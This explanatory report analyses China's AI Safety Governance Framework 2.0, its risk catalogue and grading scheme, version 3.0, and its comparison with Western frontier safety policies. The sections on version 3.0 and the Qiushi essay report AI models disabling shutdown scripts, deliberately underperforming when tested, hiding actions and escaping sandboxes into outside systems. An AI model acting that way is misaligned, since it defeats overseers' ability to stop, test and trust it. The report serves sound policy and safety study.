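# How outside analysts read China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

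## What is Framework 2.0, and who has analysed it?

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is a non-binding Chinese technical document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and pairs them with countermeasures. The national standards committee TC260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards, released it on 15 September 2025, a year after version 1.0. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including biased training data, deepfakes, unemployment, terrorists gaining weapons knowledge and loss of human control over AI systems. Version 3.0 replaced it on 14 September 2026.

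Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, give two reasons for people abroad to study the list, even though it is non-binding. It shows what the people who advise China's government on AI are worried about, and it may preview the technical standards and regulations that come next. Those standards would matter well beyond China's borders because China builds so much of the world's AI.

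### Authorship and legal status

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, guided the project. The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write the text, which came out as a technical document of TC260. This account comes from the CAC's own announcement, which the newsletter Geopolitechs reprints in English in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The acknowledgements list influential technical bodies close to the government, leading laboratories and universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Some of the firms that build China's AI models therefore helped to write the list of those models' risks. Their involvement presumably made the list better informed, and it probably also made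 the countermeasures easier for the companies to follow.

Version 3.0 had somewhat different drafters. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice from the state news agency Xinhua, lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the CAC among the drafters and does not mention CNCERT/CC.

The commentators agree that Framework 2.0 is not legally binding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes it as voluntary guidance, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, call it "a non-binding guidance document". China does have binding AI rules, such as the CAC's Interim Measures of August 2023, under which a company whose public chatbot could sway opinion or mobilise people must register the model and pass a security assessment before release. Framework 2.0 adds no such duty,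 and a developer who ignored it would break the law only where another rule required the same thing.

The newsletter Geopolitechs sees this as a strategy. The CAC has not hurried to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and the newsletter thinks it keeps its influence through TC260 and the framework's yearly updates. Sheehan and Singer compare the document to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster.

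### What the document contains

In the preface, the drafters explain why a new version came so soon. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a report for the state newspaper *China Daily*, says they wrote that progress in AI had been "beyond expectation". They cited the arrival of strong reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and the release of small, efficient open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

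The framework then sets out five governance principles. Four carry over from 1.0: leave room for innovation while guarding against harm, adjust quickly as risks change, combine technical and managerial safeguards, and cooperate internationally. The fifth, which is new, calls for trustworthy uses of AI and for preventing loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

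The remaining parts are the catalogue of risks, the technical countermeasures, a chapter of broader governance measures, and safety guidelines for each stage of a system's life. The drafters meant these parts to be read together. For example, they list deepfakes in the catalogue as a risk of AI's use. Their technical measures include watermarking, which hides a machine-readable mark in generated content. In the governance chapter, they ask for ways to trace such content back to its source. In the guidelines, they say operators should keep logs and apply the watermarks, and they recommend detection tools for settings where evidence is collected, such as courts.

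Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures in the guidelines, covering research and development, deployment, operation and use. For example, developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version, and deployers should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities. A new appendix lists "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", starting with human control.

### Three categories of risk

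The catalogue has three categories.

*Inherent risks* come from the technology itself. A model may be biased, invent facts, or give answers that nobody can explain, and attackers may poison its training data.

*Application risks* arise when people use or misuse AI. They include fraud, cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and failures in critical infrastructure.

*Derivative risks* are the wider effects on society and the environment once AI is widely used. The drafters write that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished", and that demand for traditional labour falls as a result. They worry about the electricity, land and water that computing centres consume, about students losing the capacity to learn and create on their own, and about users growing emotionally dependent on human-like chatbots. They also include the risk that AI might one day compete with humanity for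 control.

Commentators disagree about whether the third category is new. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC), says it is. Geopolitechs says all three categories were already in 1.0.

SESEC is right. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) identifies risks "from two perspectives: the technology itself and its application", and its risk chapter has exactly those two headings. Geopolitechs lists data centres' electricity use and students' loss of creativity among the derivative risks of 1.0, but that chapter mentions neither. The newsletter seems to have applied 2.0's risk categories to the older text.

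The mistake does have some basis in version 1.0, which had a group called "ethical risks" inside its application category, with three entries: worsening discrimination, upheaval in the traditional social order, and AI that becomes uncontrollable. All three themes appear among 2.0's derivative risks, the last two in nearly the same words. The drafters turned the old subheading into a category and added much new material. Chinese officials were therefore considering runaway AI before 2025, even though the "derivative risks" category is new in 2.0.

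### Risk grading

The other large addition is a method for deciding how serious a risk is. Version 1.0 had only asked for AI systems to be classified and graded by their features, functions and uses. Framework 2.0 grades the risk, on three factors:

- the application scenario, meaning what people use the system for;
- the level of intelligence of the system;
- the scale of the application.

The result is one of five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

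In a hypothetical case, graded here for illustration, a hospital gives its doctors a diagnostic chatbot. The scenario is sensitive because a wrong answer can injure a patient. The level of intelligence is middling because the chatbot suggests a diagnosis and a doctor decides. The scale is small because only one hospital uses it. The third risk level, "considerable", seems about right.

If the vendor sold the chatbot to two thousand hospitals and let it order tests and prescribe drugs without a doctor's signature, the scenario would still be medicine, but the scale would be much larger. The level of intelligence would also be higher, if that factor includes how much a system does on its own. The grade should then rise to "major", and a regulator worried about the same error occurring in every hospital on the same day might choose the next grade up. The same underlying model would be graded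 "low" for answering questions about visiting hours at the front desk. Each use is graded separately, so one model can have several grades at once.

Another reader could grade these cases differently, which is a weakness of the method as the commentators describe it. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report a rule for combining the three factors into a level, so it is unclear, for example, whether a very large scale outweighs a harmless purpose. Sheehan and Singer call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it to their own field, and ten days after the release TC260 began recruiting organisations to write a formal grading standard.

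### From "declaration" to "instruction manual"

Geopolitechs calls version 1.0 a "declaration" of why and in which directions China should govern AI, and version 2.0 an "instruction manual" for doing it. This description is only partly accurate.

The rewritten guidelines are the best evidence for this. Version 1.0 gave separate advice to developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. Framework 2.0 instead organises its advice by stage, from development to use. SESEC thinks this leaves fewer gaps and better fits how companies build AI products. That seems plausible, since one company often plays several of the roles that version 1.0 treated separately.

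But 1.0 was more than a declaration, because it had its own chapter of technical measures. Some were quite specific, such as keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets. Geopolitechs itself calls 1.0 a "toolbox" in the same article.

Parts of Framework 2.0 are too vague to serve as a manual. Sheehan and Singer consider it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. Version 1.0 had already noted that flaws in a foundation model pass to the products built on it. Version 2.0 applies this point to open models and adds that they make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" Its countermeasure is a single sentence, which says that assessment of how flaws spread "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer find this "unsatisfying", and it doesn't tell an engineer what to do.

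### The commentators

Sheehan and Singer wrote the fullest of these outside readings, a month after the release. They direct the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and Singer also convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. They take the document seriously as a roadmap meant mainly for China's own standards bodies, ministries and developers, but not as proof that priorities have changed. They point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that to change. They also judge that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, in words and in practice.

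Kwan Yee Ng, who works at Concordia AI, describes it in the talk *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. It is not part of the state, but its partners include people close to the drafting of Chinese standards. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework for AI developers with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In March 2026 the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety, according to issue 26 of Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. These ties give Concordia unusually good information, and perhaps some reason to be tactful.

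Concordia AI has nonetheless criticised the framework. In issue 17 of *AI Safety in China* (2024), it credited version 1.0 with substantial treatment of frontier risks, the large-scale dangers from the most capable models, but said the technical measures mostly did not address them. *AI Safety in China* also carried a brief on version 3.0 on 23 September 2026, nine days after the release. The new version keeps the three categories and adds a scheme for AI agents, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

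Geopolitechs and SESEC are narrower in scope. Geopolitechs, Patrick Zhang's newsletter, is most useful for explaining which institution is gaining influence and why the CAC prefers a technical document to a law. It is less reliable on the Framework's wording, as its error about the three categories suggests. SESEC monitors Chinese standards for Europe. Its summary is short, almost free of opinion, and accurate on the points that can be checked against the text of 1.0. It is useful for learning what changed, but offers little on whether the changes will work.

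Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, who work at universities in China, Britain and the United States, want Chinese regulators to build on the framework with stricter rules. These would require AI developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit to safeguards in advance.

Two Chinese experts who are not independent of the project also appear repeatedly in this commentary. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new version a "major leap" in the logic of governance, in a commentary that the CAC published on its website. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote an explainer that calls the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong but caution that such explainers are an imperfect guide to what regulators will do. The explainers are better evidence of how influential scholars in China understand the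 text, or at least of how they are willing to describe it in public.

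## How seriously does it take catastrophic misuse and loss of control?

Framework 2.0 uses the phrase "loss of control" for two different dangers. In its passage on weapons, it warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger there is that AI does what a dangerous user asks. Elsewhere the phrase means runaway AI, as most Western readers would expect. Counting every use of the phrase as a reference to runaway AI would overstate how often the document raises that risk.

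### Weapons knowledge

On weapons, Framework 2.0 says that "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" through retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system looks up documents and uses them to write its answer. Sheehan and Singer think this passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with both civilian and military uses during training.

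The main remedy analysts quote is to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of the training set. Version 1.0 already contained that advice, so version 2.0 improves the description of the danger more than the remedy.

Filtering training data is also a rather poor remedy for this danger. Suppose a developer removes every paper on nerve agents from the training data, and a customer then connects the model to a search engine. The model can find such a paper on request and explain it, because it learned ordinary chemistry from textbooks that no developer would remove. Filtering still helps, particularly with open-weight models, whose answers the developer cannot filter after release. But it does little about retrieval, the route the drafters name. They also propose other measures, so the gap may be smaller than this pairing of danger and remedy suggests.

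Chinese government documents give uneven attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from AI. In a November 2025 arms control white paper, the State Council Information Office wrote that risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals were "increasingly prominent". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the white paper appears to be the first central government policy document to highlight that danger. Its sections on nuclear and biological weapons do not mention AI. Concordia suggests that the white paper emphasized chemical risks because the government wanted to show off a workshop on AI and chemical safety it had just co-hosted.

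### Why Beijing worries less about terrorists

Matt Sheehan thinks people in China have long been more sceptical of these risks than Americans. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a podcast conversation from May 2026, he gave an explanation he called "half-baked". Americans expect to be the first target of any foreign terrorist, so their usual example is a terrorist with a bioweapon. Chinese officials also say they fear terrorism, but they mostly mean domestic terrorists from one ethnic group.

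Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, called this "a bad take". In his view, the Communist Party under Xi Jinping plans for catastrophe more than any other regime he can think of. He attributes its relative calm about AI and CBRN weapons to assumptions about how AI differs from existing capabilities, and thinks those assumptions may be changing. Sheehan replied that the party does feel besieged, but by the United States rather than terrorist groups.

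The disagreement matters because the two explanations predict different reactions to new evidence. If Gewirtz is right, test results showing that a model helps a novice make a pathogen should change officials' minds in Beijing. If Sheehan is right, the same results might not, because officials would expect the attacker to strike somebody else. Gewirtz suggested looking at Japan, which has suffered a sarin attack. If the Japanese are no more anxious about AI than other people, past experience of terrorism probably explains little.

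Neither had data on this. The host, Jordan Schneider, added that people in China can barely discuss terrorism in public, which makes their silence weak evidence for either view. Official statements slightly favour Gewirtz's view, though condemning terrorism is easy for any government. Framework 2.0 mentions terrorists, and nine days after its release a vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, warned the UN Security Council about terrorist misuse of AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

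### Open-weight models

Sheehan and Singer are right to find the countermeasure for open-weight models "unsatisfying". An assessment of how flaws spread would help a bank that unknowingly builds a product on a vulnerable open model, but it would do nothing about a criminal who downloads the same model and deliberately strips out its safeguards, which is the other danger the drafters raise.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) diagnoses the risks of open models better than version 2.0 did a year earlier. It explains that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can send a fix to every copy. But it does not treat open release as uniquely dangerous. The same entry criticises closed models because the vendor alone sets the rules and outsiders cannot easily audit them.

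Version 3.0 also contains prohibitions on downloading and using open-source models, according to an interviewer for the state broadcaster CCTV in a programme reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). As the interviewer described them, these rules concern people who obtain a model, not whether a developer should release it, which is arguably the more important question.

### Runaway AI

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, compares the loss-of-control scenario in versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework. In version 1.0 (2024), the drafters did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In version 2.0 (2025), they added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence could trigger this scenario.

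Their first remedy, in the appendix on trustworthy AI, is a control system at critical stages that leaves the final decision to people. For "extreme situations", the drafters suggest "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker normally halts a system automatically when it crosses a limit, and one-click control presumably lets an operator halt it by hand.

Both precautions are sensible for a trading system or a factory robot, but they work only if the system doesn't interfere with the off switch and runs on machines the operator controls. Neither condition would hold for the AI the drafters describe, which has made a leap in intelligence and copied itself elsewhere.

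### Evidence of a real shift

Sheehan and Singer still see the deeper treatment of catastrophic risk as a significant change. Chinese talk about AI safety had been mostly symbolic, and they think Beijing may be starting to add substance to it by working through specific risks and countermeasures.

The timing of the release suggests that the framework's warnings about catastrophic misuse and loss of control were not aimed mainly at foreign readers. The CAC published 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly met the following week and China presented a different AI initiative there. The framework did come with an official English translation, but if foreign readers had been the main audience, China would probably have presented the warnings at the UN.

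The Chinese experts who explained the document to the public went further. Hong Yanqing wrote that it had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations, citing AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Wang Yingchun saw the basic aim shift from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. China Daily summarises him as saying that the framework should protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Reuters also found an expert interpretation on the CAC's website that refers to a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario.

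These experts have every reason to make the project sound important, so what they chose to praise is more informative than the praise itself. Wang wrote about human survival rather than risk grading or jobs, and he did so on the website of the CAC, the regulator that guided the work. That would be a strange choice if the CAC found the subject embarrassing. Some of the vocabulary is probably borrowed, however. Hong told China Daily (2025) that through 2.0 China was aligning itself further with international norms and responding to shared concepts such as trustworthy AI.

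### Reasons for caution

Weapons misuse, malicious open models and AI escaping human control are a few of the nearly thirty risks the framework lists, and the list doesn't show which of them the party would put money or political effort into. The authorities' later actions are better evidence of its priorities.

On 22 September 2025, a week after releasing 2.0, TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. One example of the most serious level of emergency is mass AI misinformation that threatens national security. Concordia AI found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks but nothing on loss of control or other dangerous misuse. This omission suggests that the committee did not see loss of control as a practical problem, since emergency guidelines were the obvious place to address it.

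When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added an article on AI that Concordia reads as creating no new obligations for developers. In April 2026 regulators finalised rules on human-like AI, which deal with addiction and the effects on minors. Sheehan thinks the party is repeating its approach to the internet, where it first controlled speech, then spread the technology through the economy, and only later governed the wider effects. He thinks AI is just entering that last phase. The standards that came out of version 1.0 before 2.0 appeared also fit this pattern, since the finished ones that Sheehan and Singer mention are about labelling AI-generated content.

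The industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), ranked the risks in a report of November 2025. According to Concordia AI, CAICT considers how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but relatively mild. Loss of control over human-level AI gets "medium-low priority" because it would be very severe but CAICT thinks it unlikely in the near term. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

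CAICT left CBRN risks out of its 58 pages altogether. This surprised Concordia, because the think tank's own president had stressed them in public.

CAICT answers to a different ministry from the CAC, so TC260 might rank the same risks differently. CAICT ranked loss of control low because it considered the risk remote, so evidence that existing models already resist control would raise its rank under the same method.

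The most direct testimony comes from some of the people involved, whom Sheehan asked what the new safety language meant for policy. They told him that the subject was on the agenda, but "we don't know what we think about it". Sheehan reported this in May 2026, but the exchange took place in about September 2025, so it is evidence of their thinking when 2.0 came out. It also relies on his recollection of what unnamed people said.

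Even so, it is the most believable account of the document available, because it explains why the drafters could describe catastrophic risks at some length and then propose such thin remedies. By the time Sheehan spoke, Anthropic's Mythos model, with its powerful cyberattack abilities, had changed the situation again. Some of his sources said Chinese officials regarded the model as one more cybersecurity problem, while others said officials seemed "pretty shook".

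### What changed in version 3.0

By September 2026, TC260 had written in the preface to 3.0 that AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating trend, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. TC260 calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun human foresight and control. Thorbecke (2026) highlights the same passage in a newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, though the summary printed above the column uses "may show", which is weaker than the Chinese wording.

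A new entry in the risk catalogue concerns models whose behaviour departs from what people expect. To finish a task, the drafters write, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In a box beside the entry, they cite industry reports of three kinds of incident:

- models that kept working after a shutdown command, by altering or disabling the shutdown script;
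- models that noticed they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done;
- models that broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real outside systems.

The drafters name no companies, but the last item closely resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Straits Times notes that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got around a sandbox, or closed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

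Framework 2.0's remedy, one-click control, is of little use if a model can edit the shutdown script, as the shutdown reports describe. The drafters of version 3.0 seem to recognise this. They write that such behaviour poses new challenges for keeping AI controllable and interruptible, and for trusting the results of safety tests. They list this behaviour under inherent risks, next to hallucination. Version 2.0 classed the contest between AI and humanity for control as a derivative risk. Version 3.0 keeps escape from human control in that category but also treats disobedience as a defect of the models themselves.

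AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, get more new space than any other topic. The appendix on agents is nine pages long in Chinese, while the one on risk grading is three. In an interview reprinted by 华侨网, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the emphasis by saying that what agents do online now has effects in the physical world.

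Much of this material is security engineering. The catalogue entry on agents covers excessive permissions, misread goals, tampered tools and corrupted memory. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a 90-page report on agents that TC260 published earlier in 2026 had a similar focus, although the report's limits on autonomy suggested some concern about losing human control. Joint guidelines issued in May by the CAC and other authorities also list "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents. "Loss of control" can now refer to an AI office assistant deleting the wrong files or to a threat to humanity, so readers have to check which sense applies in a Chinese document.

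A sign of movement on weapons came just before the framework's release, when Concordia AI reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged risks at the intersection of AI and biology, along with loss of control.

The sceptics' point about priorities still holds. Version 3.0 still calls the promotion of innovation the first task. On catastrophic risks, its general principles call for studying norms that everyone could accept, but don't set any. It also counts foreign export controls on chips and software among AI's inherent safety risks, so its use of "safety" remains very broad. The framework is still voluntary, though Wen expects regulators to measure companies against it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) concludes that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which fits 3.0 fairly well. But it is harder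 to maintain that 2.0's loss-of-control language was decoration, since 3.0 returned to the subject a year later with specific incidents.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 the warning appeared in a much more authoritative publication, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. In an essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

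In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet, but gives reasons for doubt. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and its author does not call for slowing down. The meaning of the key term is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand it more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

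The warning takes up a single sentence, after deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Most of the essay is about poor countries' lack of access to AI, slow international negotiations and the export controls of "certain countries". The mention of extinction supports the essay's argument that no country can manage alone, and it may be there mainly for that purpose. But eleven days later the journal's website, 求是网, reissued the first part of the essay as a separate article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), and kept the sentence. The editors could easily have cut it then, which suggests they didn't regard it as a slip.

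The November essay had precedents. Xi said in a July speech that AI should "always remain under human control". A week later, a commentator on the *Qiushi* website, 钟言 (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, discussed the Hugging Face break-in, retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, and reported a growing view that loss of control is a real risk and no longer science fiction. The November essay therefore looks like another step towards party outlets discussing the danger more openly, and weak evidence of a new policy. Its first proposal is to use AI to speed up governance. The July commentator was blunter, writing that the answer is certainly not to refuse to develop or use AI, and blamed the break-in on America's market-led approach.

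## How does it compare with Western frontier safety frameworks?

Framework 2.0 is a standards committee's advice to a whole country, from ministries and developers to ordinary users. A company frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for its own models, in which it names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and explains what it will do if it finds one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) set out what these company policies must contain.

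A missing rule therefore matters more in some documents than in others. OpenAI's policy exists to set rules such as when to hold back a dangerous model, so leaving that rule out would be a serious omission. TC260 could reasonably leave it out of a national catalogue of risks if a Chinese law or technical standard included it.

Sheehan and Singer compare 2.0 with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Navigating Global AI Governance*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, compares it with the EU's AI Act. This section compares 2.0 with company policies, the Code of Practice and SB 53, using those documents and analysts' accounts of 2.0.

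| | Framework 2.0 | Company frameworks | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | TC260 and CNCERT/CC, with researchers and companies | The developer | Experts convened by the EU | California's legislature |
| Addressee | Regulators, developers, deployers and users in China | The developer's own staff | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Large frontier developers |
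| Risks | Nearly thirty, from biased data to runaway AI | Mostly weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Systemic risks | Catastrophic risks |
| Capability thresholds | None reported; five risk levels for uses of AI | In 9 of 12 policies | Required | Required, but the developer chooses them |
| Tests | Recommended | Promised, usually before release | Required | Required, by the developer's own method |
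| Stopping rule | Emergency controls for running systems | Halts to deployment in 9 policies, to development in 8 | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Whatever the developer has promised |
| Legal force | None | None of its own | A way to show compliance with the AI Act | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

### NIST and the EU AI Act

The TC260 and NIST frameworks have similar legal status, and both address any organisation that builds or uses AI. They differ more in content. NIST's framework advises organisations to govern, map, measure and manage their risks, and lets each decide how much risk to tolerate. TC260's starts from a list of risks and offers regulators a common scale for grading them.

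NIST is also clearer about when to stop, although it cannot enforce its guidance. It advises organisations to stop developing and deploying AI where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks.

ISACA calls the AI Act's risk classification "technology-centric", which is odd because the Act mostly sorts AI systems by what people use them for, much as 2.0's risk grading does. A more important difference is that the Act's top category consists of prohibited uses, while 2.0's top level, "extremely serious", cannot prohibit anything because the document is non-binding.

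### Thresholds for models, levels for uses

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve company policies that existed in December 2025. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The group has no Chinese companies, but "Western" is a loose label for it because it includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

Most of these policies depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Google DeepMind calls them "critical capability levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. To set them, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the minimum set of abilities a model would need for each.

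The twelve companies cover far fewer risks than TC260. Most concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only Cohere and NVIDIA list discrimination, and none lists unemployment or electricity consumption, both of which 2.0 includes.

The capability thresholds in Western frameworks apply to a model whatever its owner plans to do with it, while TC260's risk levels apply to uses. TC260's approach is better for a biased hiring tool, because the harm depends on who uses the tool and how many people they use it on, but it works badly for a model that can help make a weapon.

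### A model that helps with a biological weapon

A developer testing a new model before release could plausibly find that someone with a biology degree and no special training could use it to make a known pathogen. METR notes that OpenAI described early versions of its deep research system, before it added safeguards, as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help of this kind.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company policy that METR excerpts, the developer would proceed as follows:

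1. It compares the result with the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This model does.
2. It holds back the release until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it protects the model with appropriate security controls during development.
3. It checks the "Critical" threshold. A model reaches that level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process without a human. In that case the developer needs sufficient safeguards even to continue development.

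The model in the example is rated High but not Critical, so under the policy OpenAI could keep developing it but could not release it until the company itself judged the safeguards good enough.

Framework 2.0 describes the danger, but the developer itself would have to grade the risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale. If it planned to sell the model as a homework helper, the scenario would be harmless. One grader might still choose "extremely serious" because the model is so capable and would have millions of users. Another might choose "considerable" because they wouldn't expect homework help to involve pathogens.

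Removing weapons data from the training set, the remedy analysts quote most, also comes too late, because the developer has already trained the model. The developer could retrain it without the data, at great expense, or rely on other safeguards.

Framework 2.0 does not require developers to stop developing or releasing a model. It is non-binding, and the measures closest to a halt, such as circuit breakers, apply to systems already in operation. A cautious developer could treat these measures as a reason to delay a release, but it would have to set that rule itself.

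Version 3.0 is only slightly firmer. In it, TC260 calls for timely measures against risks to national security and to human survival and development, and for countermeasures that match the grade of a risk. Neither principle sets a threshold at which a developer should hold back a model.

Chinese law might intervene where the framework does not, because a company must pass a security assessment before it launches a public chatbot that could sway opinion. But a group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts wrote in *Science*, in an article Concordia AI summarised in 2025, that the country's rules focus on providers of AI services and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. If so, the developer in the example could avoid the assessment by publishing the model's weights for anyone to download, which would be the most dangerous way to release it.

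The group included the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They acknowledged that misuse of open-source models could pose "extreme risks" and recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported on new Chinese export controls on AI, but did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

### What the law adds in Europe and California

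European law would treat the same test result more strictly. Developers that sign the Code of Practice must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the Code, has a separate step for this decision after risks are identified and analyzed. Signing is optional, but the AI Act's duties also apply to developers that don't sign.

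California relies more on the companies' own promises. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. A developer that promised to hold back a model and then released it could face a penalty. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the maximum is $1 million per violation and that it is unclear what would count as a violation. That is a small sum for a leading AI company. The law may also encourage developers to write vague policies, which are harder to break.

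### How firm the company policies are

Many of the promises in companies' frontier safety policies are vague. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks, and gave reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that followed the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

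Their most relevant finding for the biological example is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowered its standards, others could follow without breaking their own policies. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The safeguards against loss of control were mostly descriptions of research still to be done.

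The percentages deserve less weight. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and they follow a scheme published earlier in 2025 by a group that included Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, so a developer that tested its models thoroughly but published a short policy would do badly.

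Companies also revise these policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. A company might make such a change because it understands the risk better or because it wants to keep releasing models. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell which when companies don't explain their changes.

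Western frameworks give developers a written procedure to follow when they find a dangerous capability, which 2.0 does not, but the procedure leaves them a lot of freedom. The legal duties in Europe and California reduce that freedom somewhat. Because of those duties, purely voluntary American promises are no longer the best comparison for 2.0.

### Who tests for frontier risks

On the ChinaTalk podcast in May 2026, Matt Sheehan described a "funny inverse" between Chinese and American developers. He said Chinese developers have so many compliance duties to their government that they don't add voluntary tests for frontier risks, while American developers, who have historically had few legal duties, have put a lot of energy into such tests. He judged Chinese developers' testing "nowhere near" the American level.

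This is compatible with the low scores for Western policies, because a company can run a test without promising to act on the result. American companies seem to do much more testing.

The gap is more certain than Sheehan's explanation for it. Compliance work probably takes staff and time away from other testing. But Chinese developers have also had less capable models, so they have had less reason to expect alarming results. If the burden of regulation were the main cause, voluntary testing in America should shrink as the duties under SB 53 and the AI Act grow. It is too early to tell whether it will.

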